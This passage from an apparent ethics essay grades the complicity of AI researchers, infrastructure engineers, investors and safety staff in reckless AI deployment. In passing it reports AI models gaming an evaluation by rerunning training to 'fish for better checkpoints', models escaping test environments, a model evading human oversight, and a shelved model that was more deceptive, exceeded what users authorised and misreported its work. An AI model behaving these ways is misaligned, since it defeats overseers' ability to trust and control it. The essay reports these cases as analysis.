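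AI can't yet replace the lead so easily. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two AI models 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to invent a new training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better, and one wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone who knew the field had to check everything the models produced.

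Newer models did better on the same test, but their training data probably included descriptions of the human method, so we don't know whether they could have invented it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI systems with the work that people in the same fields went on to publish. The systems got the broad directions right but were much worse at proposing specific approaches. This comparison is slightly harsh, since a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Still, the finding agrees with the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government account of how companies use AI to build AI, which describes people as still setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue.

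A lead who finds an important method might therefore cause a dangerous model to arrive days or weeks sooner. The grade is medium rather than high because other capable people are working on the same problems, and one of them would probably have found something similar soon.

These grades may not last. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved no faster than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts the full automation of AI research less than a year away. If that happens, and centrality is judged by whether the research would have happened anyway, every human researcher's centrality will fall towards zero, even if their work stays the same.

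Capabilities researchers are building the system that would replace them, and it would be absurd if that excused them. The rifle dealer could say that he was not responsible for his rival. These researchers are more like a dealer who trains his own rival and then points out that the rival would have made the sale. A researcher who helps automate research makes later colleagues less necessary, but the automation itself may be one of the most important contributions anybody makes.

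The "route taken" reading avoids this problem. The lead's method is in the dangerous model, so the lead's grade is high. Many experiments lead nowhere, so the other researcher's grade is medium.

The two researchers also differ in proximity. Before the lead's method can contribute to a reckless deployment, the company has to train a model with it, test the model and decide to deploy it. Training and testing are very likely once the method works, so most of the uncertainty is about the decision to deploy. The other researcher's assigned experiment has to succeed before any of these steps. But either researcher's proximity rises to high if they hand their own work to a powerful new model that nobody has properly tested. AI agents already write code and run experiments inside these companies, so the researcher who sets them to work may be the person deploying the model, and perhaps a co-principal.

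The lead's contribution is hard to undo because other people can copy a good method once they know about it. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A routine result that stays inside the company matters less, because the next team can ignore it.

On planning, the lead chooses what the team will try, while the other researcher follows instructions. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the share offering, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Someone who works out how to do this is helping to make the plan.

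Shared purpose is the hardest dimension to judge from outside, and these two grades are the least certain in the table. Hardly anyone at an AI company wants a catastrophe, so we should ask whether a researcher shares the aim of pressing ahead without adequate safeguards. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many employees don't. The prominent researchers John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever added comments in support. But the statement also describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone, and somebody can sincerely want everyone to slow down while trying hard to win.

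The lost prescription suggests asking how a researcher would react if the company held back a model for three months because its safeguards weren't ready. One who felt relieved would share little of the wrongful purpose, while one who was furious that a rival would release first would share a good deal of it. A lead whose reputation depends on the model is more likely to be furious, which explains the medium grade. But an individual lead could easily grade low on shared purpose, and a junior colleague high.

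### Infrastructure engineers

Computing limits how fast a company can improve its models, so the people who provide it make an important contribution. Tadepalli's formula gives computing for experiments almost as much weight as research labour, and Larsen and Dean expect restrictions on it to delay progress by a year. Companies also promise to spend more on computing than they would be likely to promise for something they could easily do without. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

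It doesn't follow that each engineer is important. We can compare one who designs and improves the systems that train models, one who repairs broken machines, and one who deploys finished models for customers.

| | Systems designer | Repair engineer | Release engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, "would it have happened anyway" | Medium | Low | Low |
| Centrality, "route taken" | High | Medium | High |
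| Proximity | Low | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Medium | High | High |
| Planning role | Medium | Low | Low |
| Shared purpose | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the designer fixes a fault in the way the company shares out work among its computers, giving researchers 10 percent more computing for their experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, research becomes about 4.4 percent faster, and after a year the company is about 16 days ahead, about 80 times what we estimated for a typical researcher. If a colleague would have found the same fault a month later, the designer gains the company only a little over a day, which is still enough for a medium grade.

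The repair engineer keeps a few machines working, and if they left, the next shift would repair the same machines. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents can already fix some research infrastructure by themselves, which makes the engineer even easier to replace. On the "route taken" reading, the grade is medium because the machines they repair may or may not be used to train a dangerous model.

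The release engineer is just as replaceable, but customers can't use the model until somebody sets it running, so the "route taken" grade is high. The engineer is also very close to the wrong, because only this last step remains once the executives have approved a reckless release. If we describe the wrong as putting a dangerous system to use, the release engineer may be carrying out part of it, like the crew that dropped flares over a target. The designer may have finished work on the same system a year earlier, so the gap in proximity between the designer and the release engineer is the widest within any of the three groups.

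The designer's proximity is also low because a company can use the same computers for many purposes, and someone other than the designer usually decides on the dangerous use. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that devotes 64 percent of its computing to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers, and much of the rest to safeguards and safety research. In their second illustration, the company has moved most of the capabilities share to other uses without needing new machines.

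That is also why the designer's work isn't completely irreversible. The repair engineer's work is easy to undo, because the company can take a machine out of use whenever it likes. The release engineer can cancel the release until it happens. Switching the model off afterwards might prevent some of the harm, but the company would already have committed the wrong. As with Anna's password, the chance to cancel counts in the engineer's favour only if they are prepared to use it.

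None of the three does much planning compared with the executives. Two of them carry out instructions, but the designer gets a medium grade because deciding how large a system to build, and how many experiments it can run at once, helps determine what the company can attempt.

Low grades for shared purpose fit infrastructure engineers' work, since an engineer who repairs computers for an AI company could do much the same job for a bank. Many of these engineers own shares in their employer, but wanting the money is different from wanting the company to cut corners. Another explanation is that some engineers never ask what the computers are for. *Excuses, excuses* argues that the industry has created workplaces in which developers can be "unthinking in their own roles and responsibilities". Such engineers don't share the wrongful purpose, but their failure to ask looks more like the separate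 fault of indifference than a good excuse.

### Investors

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold shares to the public for the first time, 1.127 billion of them at $83 each. Together with a private sale at the same time, this raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

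Very little of this money bought control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost all matters. A trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, holds another special share that lets it elect most of the board. The public's shares carry the remaining 49.9 percent, and the company warns in its filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Some large business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them.

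We therefore have to distinguish such an investor from one who helps to run a company. Suppose a fund leads an early investment in a new AI developer. It sets the terms, puts in $2 billion of the $3 billion the founders need for their first large model, and gets a seat on the board. The table compares this fund with a supplier that buys new non-voting shares in an established company, an investor who buys a few shares in a public offering, and one who buys existing shares from another investor.

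| | Lead investor with a board seat | Supplier buying new shares | Small buyer in a public offering | Buyer of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, "would it have happened anyway" | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Centrality, "route taken" | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Proximity | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Reversibility | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Planning role | High | Low | Low | Low |
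| Shared purpose | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

If the lead investor refused, the founders might spend months looking for another, and the smaller investors might lose interest. That justifies a high grade on both readings. The same fund would be far less central if it bought into Anthropic today, because the company can do without most individual investors. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the public offering and still had $131 billion of it. It also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

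The company can't go long without any investors, because its computing commitments are several times its cash. Investors as a group can also set limits. EconoTimes reports that the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

The suppliers are harder to grade. Seven technology companies were to buy the $26 billion of shares in the private sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). That is a lot of money for less than 2 percent of the company and no votes. Google's purchase gave Anthropic about $10 billion in cash, but it also cut the further amount Anthropic could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). So Google mostly provided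 sooner, and with fewer conditions, money it might have had to provide later. If centrality depends on whether the contribution would have happened anyway, Google's purchase is less central than its size suggests.

Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment. Other investors might have bought the shares, but few could have supplied the equipment, and looking at the shares alone would miss most of Broadcom's contribution. A supplier can also put pressure on a customer without having a vote. But the equipment and the shares are separate contributions, and the table grades only the shares.

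A small buyer in the public offering is almost perfectly replaceable. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and ended up selling more shares at a higher price, so there must have been plenty of other willing buyers. A buyer who paid $83,000 for 1,000 shares supplied less than a millionth of what the company received. Under Katz's test, this person would still be a contributor, as Carla is with her dress. The "route taken" grade is only medium because nobody can tell which of the company's dollars will pay for a dangerous model, and this buyer's may stay in the bank.

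Buying existing shares is different, because the money goes to the previous owner. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares in the offering itself, roughly 2 percent of the total, and overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) reports that the company received nothing from those sales. Zinner points out that once the shares began trading, trades between investors did not change what Anthropic had raised. A buyer may help support the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise money later or pay its staff in shares, but one person's effect on the price is usually too small to notice. If this counts as a contribution at all, it deserves a low grade on both readings.

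Most investors are also far from any deployment, because the company has to spend their money on computers and use those to make a model before it decides whether to release it. The lead investor is closer because of its board seat. A director may learn that a release is unsafe in time to object, and one who votes to approve it is no longer just a contributor. The board seat also explains the lead investor's high planning grade. At Anthropic, public shareholders come closest to having a say if the co-founders can't agree among themselves, because the co-founders' special share is then voted in line with the public's votes.

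An investor normally wants to make money, like the doctor who prescribed sleeping pills for a fee. But some investors also need the company to use particular means. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, lends it money and now owns part of it, and would gain less from all three if Anthropic decided to grow slowly. The lead investor may need the first model to appear before the money runs out. Both get medium grades because they resemble the doctor who wanted the husband for his research, although neither needs its company to be reckless and both would lose money after a disaster. Small buyers may have no view about the company's speed, particularly if they own it only through a fund.

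They will, however, find it hard to plead ignorance. Lichtenberg notes that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who read that and bought the shares knew at least that the company took the possibility seriously.

### What people can still undo

Suppose a researcher, an engineer and an investor all change their minds a year later. If the researcher's method has been published, that contribution is the hardest to undo, because other companies will have read the paper and some will have improved on it. Keeping the method secret helps only while the company can protect it. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that somebody could steal a company's methods and misuse them even if the company never built or released a dangerous model.

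Other things being equal, releasing a model's weights is even worse than publishing a method, because fewer steps lie between the release and misuse. People need skill and computers to train a model with a method, whereas released weights are a model that has already been trained. Neither a method nor weights can be recalled once they are public, but a company that keeps its weights to itself can stop offering the model at any time.

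The owner of a data centre can repurpose it to serve hospitals or test safeguards, but the contracts are less flexible. A company that owes $417 billion in leases has to earn the money, and the quickest way may be to release more powerful models as soon as they are ready. The accountant's loan put similar pressure on the landlord, though the comparison isn't exact, since an AI company might earn enough by selling safer products. If there is lock-in, most of it comes from the executives who signed the leases and the lenders who made them possible, and hardly any from the engineer who connected the machines.

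Selling shares doesn't undo an investment, because another investor takes over the shares and the company keeps the money. Anthropic had spent very little of what it had raised by October 2026, so in one sense the effects of those investments were still almost completely reversible. But only the company could reverse them, by choosing not to spend the money on anything dangerous. Giving investors credit for that choice would be too generous, since they have no power to make it. Their best chance to influence the company comes before they pay, when they can still ask for conditions or refuse. Google may still have some of that influence through the $10 billion it has yet to provide, unless Anthropic meets the conditions and Google has to pay.

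## Grading safety staff, whose work can both reduce and enable danger

Safety staff build the safeguards that investors can ask for. Many took their jobs to prevent the wrong we are grading them on, but a company can also use their work to release a dangerous model sooner.

Safety staff do jobs that differ enough to need separate grades. A trainer develops ways to make models follow people's intentions. A tester looks for dangerous abilities in a model, such as breaking into computer networks. An interpretability researcher studies how a model works internally. A release adviser looks at the evidence and recommends whether to launch. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes such recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

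The table uses the same scale as for the other groups. The grades cover only the help each person might give to a reckless deployment, not any harm they prevent.

| | Trainer | Tester | Interpretability researcher | Release adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, "would it have happened anyway" | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Centrality, "route taken" | High | High | Low | High |
| Proximity | Medium | High | Low | High |
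| Reversibility | Low | High | Low | High |
| Planning role | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Shared purpose | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The trainer's first four grades match the research lead's, for the same reasons. The interpretability researcher's findings may never affect a particular model, though nobody can take them back after publication.

The tester is easy to replace, because a colleague could run the same tests. But if the company won't launch a model without the results, a reckless launch depends on the tester's report, and only the leaders' decision comes after it. The tester can still withdraw the report or add a warning before the leaders decide. Testing can also be dangerous itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions models that have operated on their own outside their closed test environments, so a tester who runs a powerful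 model carelessly may be the person who deploys it.

A release adviser's refusal could delay a launch for weeks. An adviser who recommends a launch despite knowing that the safeguards are inadequate gets a medium grade for shared purpose, because they have put the launch first. If the adviser also has the final say and approves the launch, they are a co-principal.

### Training on human feedback

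Safety work might contribute to the wrong by making models useful enough to sell, making the company look trustworthy, or producing methods that also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that helped sell AI. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The company then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used this method to build ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

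Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that companies could have made nearly as good a product by training models to imitate good answers. He also thinks that people who work on RLHF learn skills they will need for better safety methods later. If safety researchers avoided everything that makes AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all.

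A critic commented on Christiano's essay that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that at least half of its effect came from RLHF. Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. If we attribute half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, then RLHF's centrality is medium by Christiano's estimate and between medium and high by the critic's.

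They also disagreed about whether Christiano was replaceable. He was confident that a team led by John Schulman would have built something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and would have stopped if somebody had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. This is a good reply, because if the same argument might have persuaded all the safety researchers to stop, they can't excuse their work by saying that another of them would have done it.

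Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, soon provided some evidence for the critic's view. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and if so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF.

Lepora and Goodin would also ask what the researchers could have foreseen. The critic recalls arguing for two years that RLHF would make AI easier to sell, so at least some of the researchers had heard the warning. By the critic's account, Christiano replied that if RLHF mattered so much commercially, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on it. That inference was reasonable at the time, but ChatGPT's success makes it look weaker now.

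Christiano concedes that he could have waited. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to better safety methods, but those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought. This matters for centrality, because waiting would have given up little of the benefit and avoided some of the acceleration.

### Credibility and capability

OpenAI's 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example of safety work making a model easier to sell. In August, OpenAI's tests could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the company's safety policy. The company slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model less than four weeks later, restricting its strongest hacking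 abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company made the model much harder to trick into ignoring its restrictions and started monitoring everything such models did internally. It probably would not have launched the model without these protections, so the safety staff delayed Astra and then made its release possible. If the protections were good enough, the staff helped with a responsible release and there was no wrong for them to be complicit in. If not, they helped release a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems.

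Safety staff can also help a company by lending it their reputation. Ciurria (2026) argues in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* that AI companies hire ethicists to approve projects that the companies don't intend to change. Ciurria borrows the term "ethics washing" from Lisa Herzog and colleagues, who use it for cases where a researcher's conclusions won't significantly affect whether a company adopts a technology. One of Ciurria's examples is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after refusing to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models.

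Herzog's definition suggests a test for safety staff. If a company would release every model on the same day whatever its testers found, the testers' reports would serve mainly to reassure the public, and the testers should ask themselves why they write them. But the result depends on what the company does with the reports, so a sincere tester can fail the test without knowing it.

Other safety methods can make models more capable. An interpretability researcher who discovers why a model loses track of long tasks has also shown the capabilities team what to fix. Carlsmith thinks that some people concerned about AI safety have been too careful to avoid such side effects, though he sees arguments on both sides. He also accepts that Anthropic's researchers have helped speed up AI in the past, citing Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models.

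*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt new safety methods, which will slow them down and let a reckless company take the lead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about RLHF, because a method that makes models more profitable doesn't hold back the companies that use it, and reckless companies will want it too. The argument is more convincing for expensive tests that customers never notice.

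### When safety work stopped a release

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". Testers are most valuable before an irreversible step like publishing weights.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them what work it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) adds that, according to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive in internal tests. Ray (2026),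 in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a model that was better in at least one way customers would notice. This is good evidence against the idea that safety staff only approve what their company has already decided.

The decision was still limited. OpenAI went on offering GPT-6 Astra, which it has warned can sometimes evade human oversight. A company can also use a model internally after keeping it from customers, and a model that exceeds its authority could be dangerous there too. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but the "extremely high bar" she described was for models released to users. Cancelling a launch also makes a company look careful, which may lead people to trust its next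 model too much.

An individual tester's credit is also hard to judge. If a colleague would have found the same faults a day later, the tester prevented very little by finding them first. Being replaceable reduces a person's credit for preventing a wrong, just as it reduces their blame for contributing to one.

### No negative contributions

In Lepora and Goodin's framework, the contribution factor measures help given to a wrong, and its lowest value is zero. A paper on fertility medicine, *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, lists what determines the factor's size, and the list doesn't include harm that a doctor prevented. A tester whose report leads a company to shelve a dangerous model therefore scores zero for that report, the same as a colleague who did nothing.

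Lepora and Goodin do take prevention into account, but only when they ask whether a contribution was right on balance.

Suppose that without a tester named Lena, there is a 60 percent chance that her company will recklessly release a model, and that a release would do 100 units of harm on average. Lena finds a flaw that lets criminals get round the model's restrictions, and the company fixes it. She then signs a report on the improved model, which reassures the company's leaders. The chance of a release rises to 63 percent, but a release would now do only 40 units of harm on average. We can assume that a release would still be reckless at 40 units.

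- Without Lena, the expected harm is 0.60 × 100, or 60 units.
- With Lena, it is 0.63 × 40, or 25.2 units.
- The fix prevents 0.60 × 60, or 36 units.
- The extra chance of a release adds 0.03 × 40, or 1.2 units.

Lena has therefore reduced the expected harm by 34.8 units. But the contribution factor includes only the extra 3 percentage points in the chance of a release. Her centrality is 0.03 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.05, and multiplying it by the 63 percent chance of a release gives a contribution of 0.03. If she shares none of the wrongful purpose and is fully responsible, her pro tanto blame is 1 × 40 × 0.03, or 1.2. An engineer who repairs a few machines, and raises the chance of an equally harmful release by a hundredth of a percentage point, has a pro tanto blame of 0.004. Lena's pro tanto blame is 300 times the engineer's, though she has made everybody much safer and the engineer has not.

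It seems better to keep the harm people contribute separate from the harm they prevent, as Lepora and Goodin do, than to subtract one from the other. Whenever we compare people, we should give both figures: Lena contributed 1.2 units of harm and prevented 36, while the engineer contributed 0.004 and prevented none. Subtracting would give Lena a score of −34.8, which would reflect the good she did. But she could then leak a dangerous method that did 20 units of harm and still have a negative score, and nobody would think that her earlier work excused the leak.

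The result also depends on whether we grade one act or the whole job. Lena found the weakness and signed the report. Once the company had fixed the weakness, her signature added 1.2 units of harm and prevented none. If we grade only the signature, she has to justify it and has no obvious defence, but she has an excellent defence if we grade her whole job, which includes finding the weakness.

Which is fairer depends on whether she could have reported the weakness and then refused to sign. If she could have, the fix can't justify her signature, because the fix didn't depend on it. But if the company lets people test its models only if they also sign the reports, she has to take or refuse the job as a whole, and we should judge it as a whole. Even then, we should judge separately any act that the job didn't require. A tester who leaves an embarrassing result out of a report can't defend the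 omission by pointing to a year of good work.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for nearly seven years and spent much of that time studying the risks of AI. He left for Anthropic in November 2025, and his account of the decision is one of the best insider explanations of why someone might work for a company while fearing what it builds.

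Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits of percent. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't believe anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He describes the most promising plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the problem for us, although we may struggle to check their work and they may be trying to undermine it.

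He also doesn't think that medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He would much rather have international limits that stopped everyone until people understood how to build it safely.

He still thought joining Anthropic might be the best way for him to help, and the work on Claude's behaviour suited a philosopher. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for instance by studying alarming behaviour in its models and sharing what it finds, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He admits that a better description of how Claude should behave may do little good if most of the danger comes from models that disobey it. But even an obedient model could cause a disaster by following badly written instructions exactly.

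Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company is good for the world, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution. But he says that somebody who joins one should expect, as a first approximation, to be a "multiplier/strengthener" of whatever direction it is already taking. Their own work can outweigh this by pushing the other way, though they should allow for bias when judging whether it does. Even if the results are good, he thinks it is a further question whether taking part is permissible.

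If a company raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a new employee makes it a thousandth more effective, that employee adds a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people at stake, this is 80,000 deaths on average. A safety employee who strengthens the company to the same degree has to lower the risk by more than that to do any good overall. A good safeguard might achieve this by protecting people from every model the company makes, but the standard is demanding for somebody whose work a colleague could easily have done. Unlike the contribution factor, this standard counts both the employee's help to the company and the danger they prevent.

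Greg Colbourn thought that Carlsmith's post read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith and Colbourn disagreed about how strong the objections to working there were. Chappell seems right that Carlsmith doesn't contradict himself. Someone can believe that a well-run world would forbid a company's work and also that a particular job there makes the world safer.

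Colbourn's better point was his suggestion that Carlsmith could instead work towards an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith argues in general terms that people can promote restraint from inside a company as well as from outside, but he declines to explain how he compared his own options. The omission matters on Lepora and Goodin's approach because a contribution to a wrong is much harder to justify if the same person could have done as much good without it.

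An AI-written review posted by one reader criticised Carlsmith for not exploring how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to the same conclusion. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because each researcher can sincerely think their work is the exception. Carlsmith recognises that his salary, shares and colleagues' opinions could distort his judgement. He arranged to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except on his work there, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He still accepted the shares, and some readers thought that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding it isn't.

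Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, but his post doesn't set any conditions for doing so. Michael Dickens asked what would make it right. Michaël Trazzi doubted that investors would let Amodei do it. Investors now look less likely to be the obstacle, because Anthropic's co-founders kept a majority of the votes when it sold shares to the public, but the co-founders might not want to stop either.

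Carlsmith's candour counts both for and against him. If Anthropic is doing wrong, he can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't know what he might be contributing to. But he argues publicly for limits on his own employer, so he shares very little of any purpose to press ahead without safeguards.

### The comparison with aid workers

Safety staff have much in common with the aid organisations in the Rwandan refugee camps. Both know that their work may strengthen people whose conduct they object to, and both may stay because leaving could be worse for the people in danger. In both cases, the kind of help matters. A test that reveals a model's ability to help make a weapon is like the cholera drips, because it does little to help the developer sell the model. RLHF is more like the surplus grain, because it also makes the model easier to sell.

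Aid workers could see the good they did more easily than safety staff can. Someone treating cholera could watch a patient recover, while a tester may never learn whether a fix prevented anything. Aid workers were also more independent, because the camp leaders didn't employ them. An AI company pays its safety staff, often gives them shares and can dismiss them, so they have more reason to distrust their own judgement when they conclude that they should stay.

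On the other hand, safety staff may have influence that the aid workers lacked. OpenAI cancelled a launch after its own staff had tested the model, whereas no militia leader would have cancelled an attack because of an aid worker's findings. An employee with this influence has a much better reason to stay than one whose warnings nobody reads.

MSF's French section left the camps once the medical emergency was over. Safety staff are unlikely to have such a clear moment to leave, because each new model brings new dangers and so another reason to stay. They would do well to decide in advance what would make them resign, such as the company's leaders overruling a serious warning, and to tell a friend outside the company who will remind them of it.

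## Whether the resulting order is defensible

We have graded 13 jobs and kinds of investor, but only within their own groups. The table compares the groups using the member of each with the highest planning grade: the researcher who leads a team, the engineer who designs training systems, the adviser who recommends launches, and the fund with a seat on a new developer's board. We assume that the wrong is reckless deployment and that everyone is fully responsible. The adviser's grades leave out any harm the adviser prevents.

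| | Research lead | Systems designer | Release adviser | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, "would it have happened anyway" | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Centrality, "route taken" | High | High | High | High |
| Proximity | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Reversibility | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Planning role | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Shared purpose | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

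Some of these grades change if the wrong is risk imposition, which a developer commits by building dangerous models. The research lead's proximity rises to high, because training the model is now the wrong itself. The designer's proximity rises only to medium, because somebody else still has to decide to train a dangerous model on the machines. The adviser starts work after the model exists, so can contribute only to later models, by helping the company earn money and trust. The adviser's grades for centrality (on both readings), proximity and planning therefore drop to low. The lead investor's grades stay the same, since a new company's first large model may not be dangerous.

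We can get a rough order by giving 2 points for a high grade, 1 for a medium and 0 for a low. We score reversibility the opposite way, since low reversibility is worse. Weighting the four factors equally is as arbitrary as any other weighting, but it gives us an order to test.

| Wrong | Reading of centrality | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless deployment | "Would it have happened anyway" | Research lead and lead investor 7, release adviser 5, systems designer 3 |
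| Reckless deployment | "Route taken" | Research lead 8, lead investor 7, release adviser 6, systems designer 4 |
| Risk imposition | "Would it have happened anyway" | Research lead 8, lead investor 7, systems designer 4, release adviser 1 |
| Risk imposition | "Route taken" | Research lead 9, lead investor 7, systems designer 5, release adviser 1 |

Some of these results don't depend on the points, because one person ranks at least as high as the other on every factor. The next table shows which.

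| Pair | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead and systems designer | Research lead ahead in all four | At least as high on every factor |
| Lead investor and systems designer | Lead investor ahead in all four | At least as high on every factor |
| Research lead and lead investor | Research lead ahead on "route taken"; otherwise depends on weights | The weight on centrality |
| Research lead and release adviser | Research lead ahead for risk imposition; otherwise depends on weights | The weight on proximity |
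| Lead investor and release adviser | Lead investor ahead for risk imposition; otherwise depends on weights | The weight on proximity |
| Systems designer and release adviser | Flips with the choice of wrong | For deployment, the weight on reversibility; for risk imposition, the weight on shared purpose |

The research lead and the lead investor rank closest together for reckless deployment on the "would it have happened anyway" reading. The investor is one grade higher on centrality, and the research lead's contribution is one grade harder to undo. Centrality arguably deserves more weight, since irreversibility matters mainly when our estimates may be wrong, and that would put the investor first. But this investor is backing a new company that would struggle to find other money. At an established company, the nearest equivalent is a supplier that buys new non-voting shares, and the research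 lead's grade is at least as high as the supplier's on every factor in all four versions.

The points may be unfair to the research lead compared with the release adviser. Suppose that nine in ten of the launches the adviser recommends go ahead, while only one in ten of the lead's methods ends up in a reckless release. Recommending a reckless launch is then nine times as likely to lead to the wrong as developing a method, but the adviser gets only one more point for proximity. If we treat proximity as a probability and multiply by it, the adviser could easily rank first.

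### People with less power

Capabilities researchers fall from first place to third if we compare people who make few decisions. For reckless deployment on the "would it have happened anyway" reading, a tester and a small buyer in a public offering get 2 points each, a researcher on assigned experiments gets 1 and a repair engineer gets 0. On the "route taken" reading, the tester gets 4, the buyer 3, the researcher 2 and the engineer 1.

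The tester ranks as highly complicit because the launch follows soon after the tester's report. Lena was in the same position when she signed her report, but over her whole job she prevented 30 times as much harm as she contributed. A tester can therefore rank as the most complicit person on this list and still have the best defence.

The buyer's position is harder to accept. The buyer is graded at least as high as the researcher on every factor, on both readings, so even ranking without weights implies that someone who spent $83,000 on shares is more to blame than someone who runs experiments full time, which can't be right. Even if a year of the company's progress depended entirely on the $119.5 billion it raised, and each dollar bought an equal part of the year, the buyer's money would account for about 22 seconds. We estimated that losing one researcher would put the company about five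 hours behind after a year, which is roughly 800 times as much. Both contributions still get a low grade for centrality, so reversibility decides the comparison.

Ranking without weights is therefore safe only if the grades are fine enough. This also weakens one of the firmest results above, that the research lead ranks above the systems designer. Both get a medium grade for centrality on the "would it have happened anyway" reading, but that grade covers anything from days to weeks. If the designer's work brought a dangerous model forward by 16 days and the lead's method by three, the lead would no longer be at least as high as the designer on every factor. The lead would probably still come first because of the other four factors, but somebody could reasonably disagree.

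### Three pairs of people

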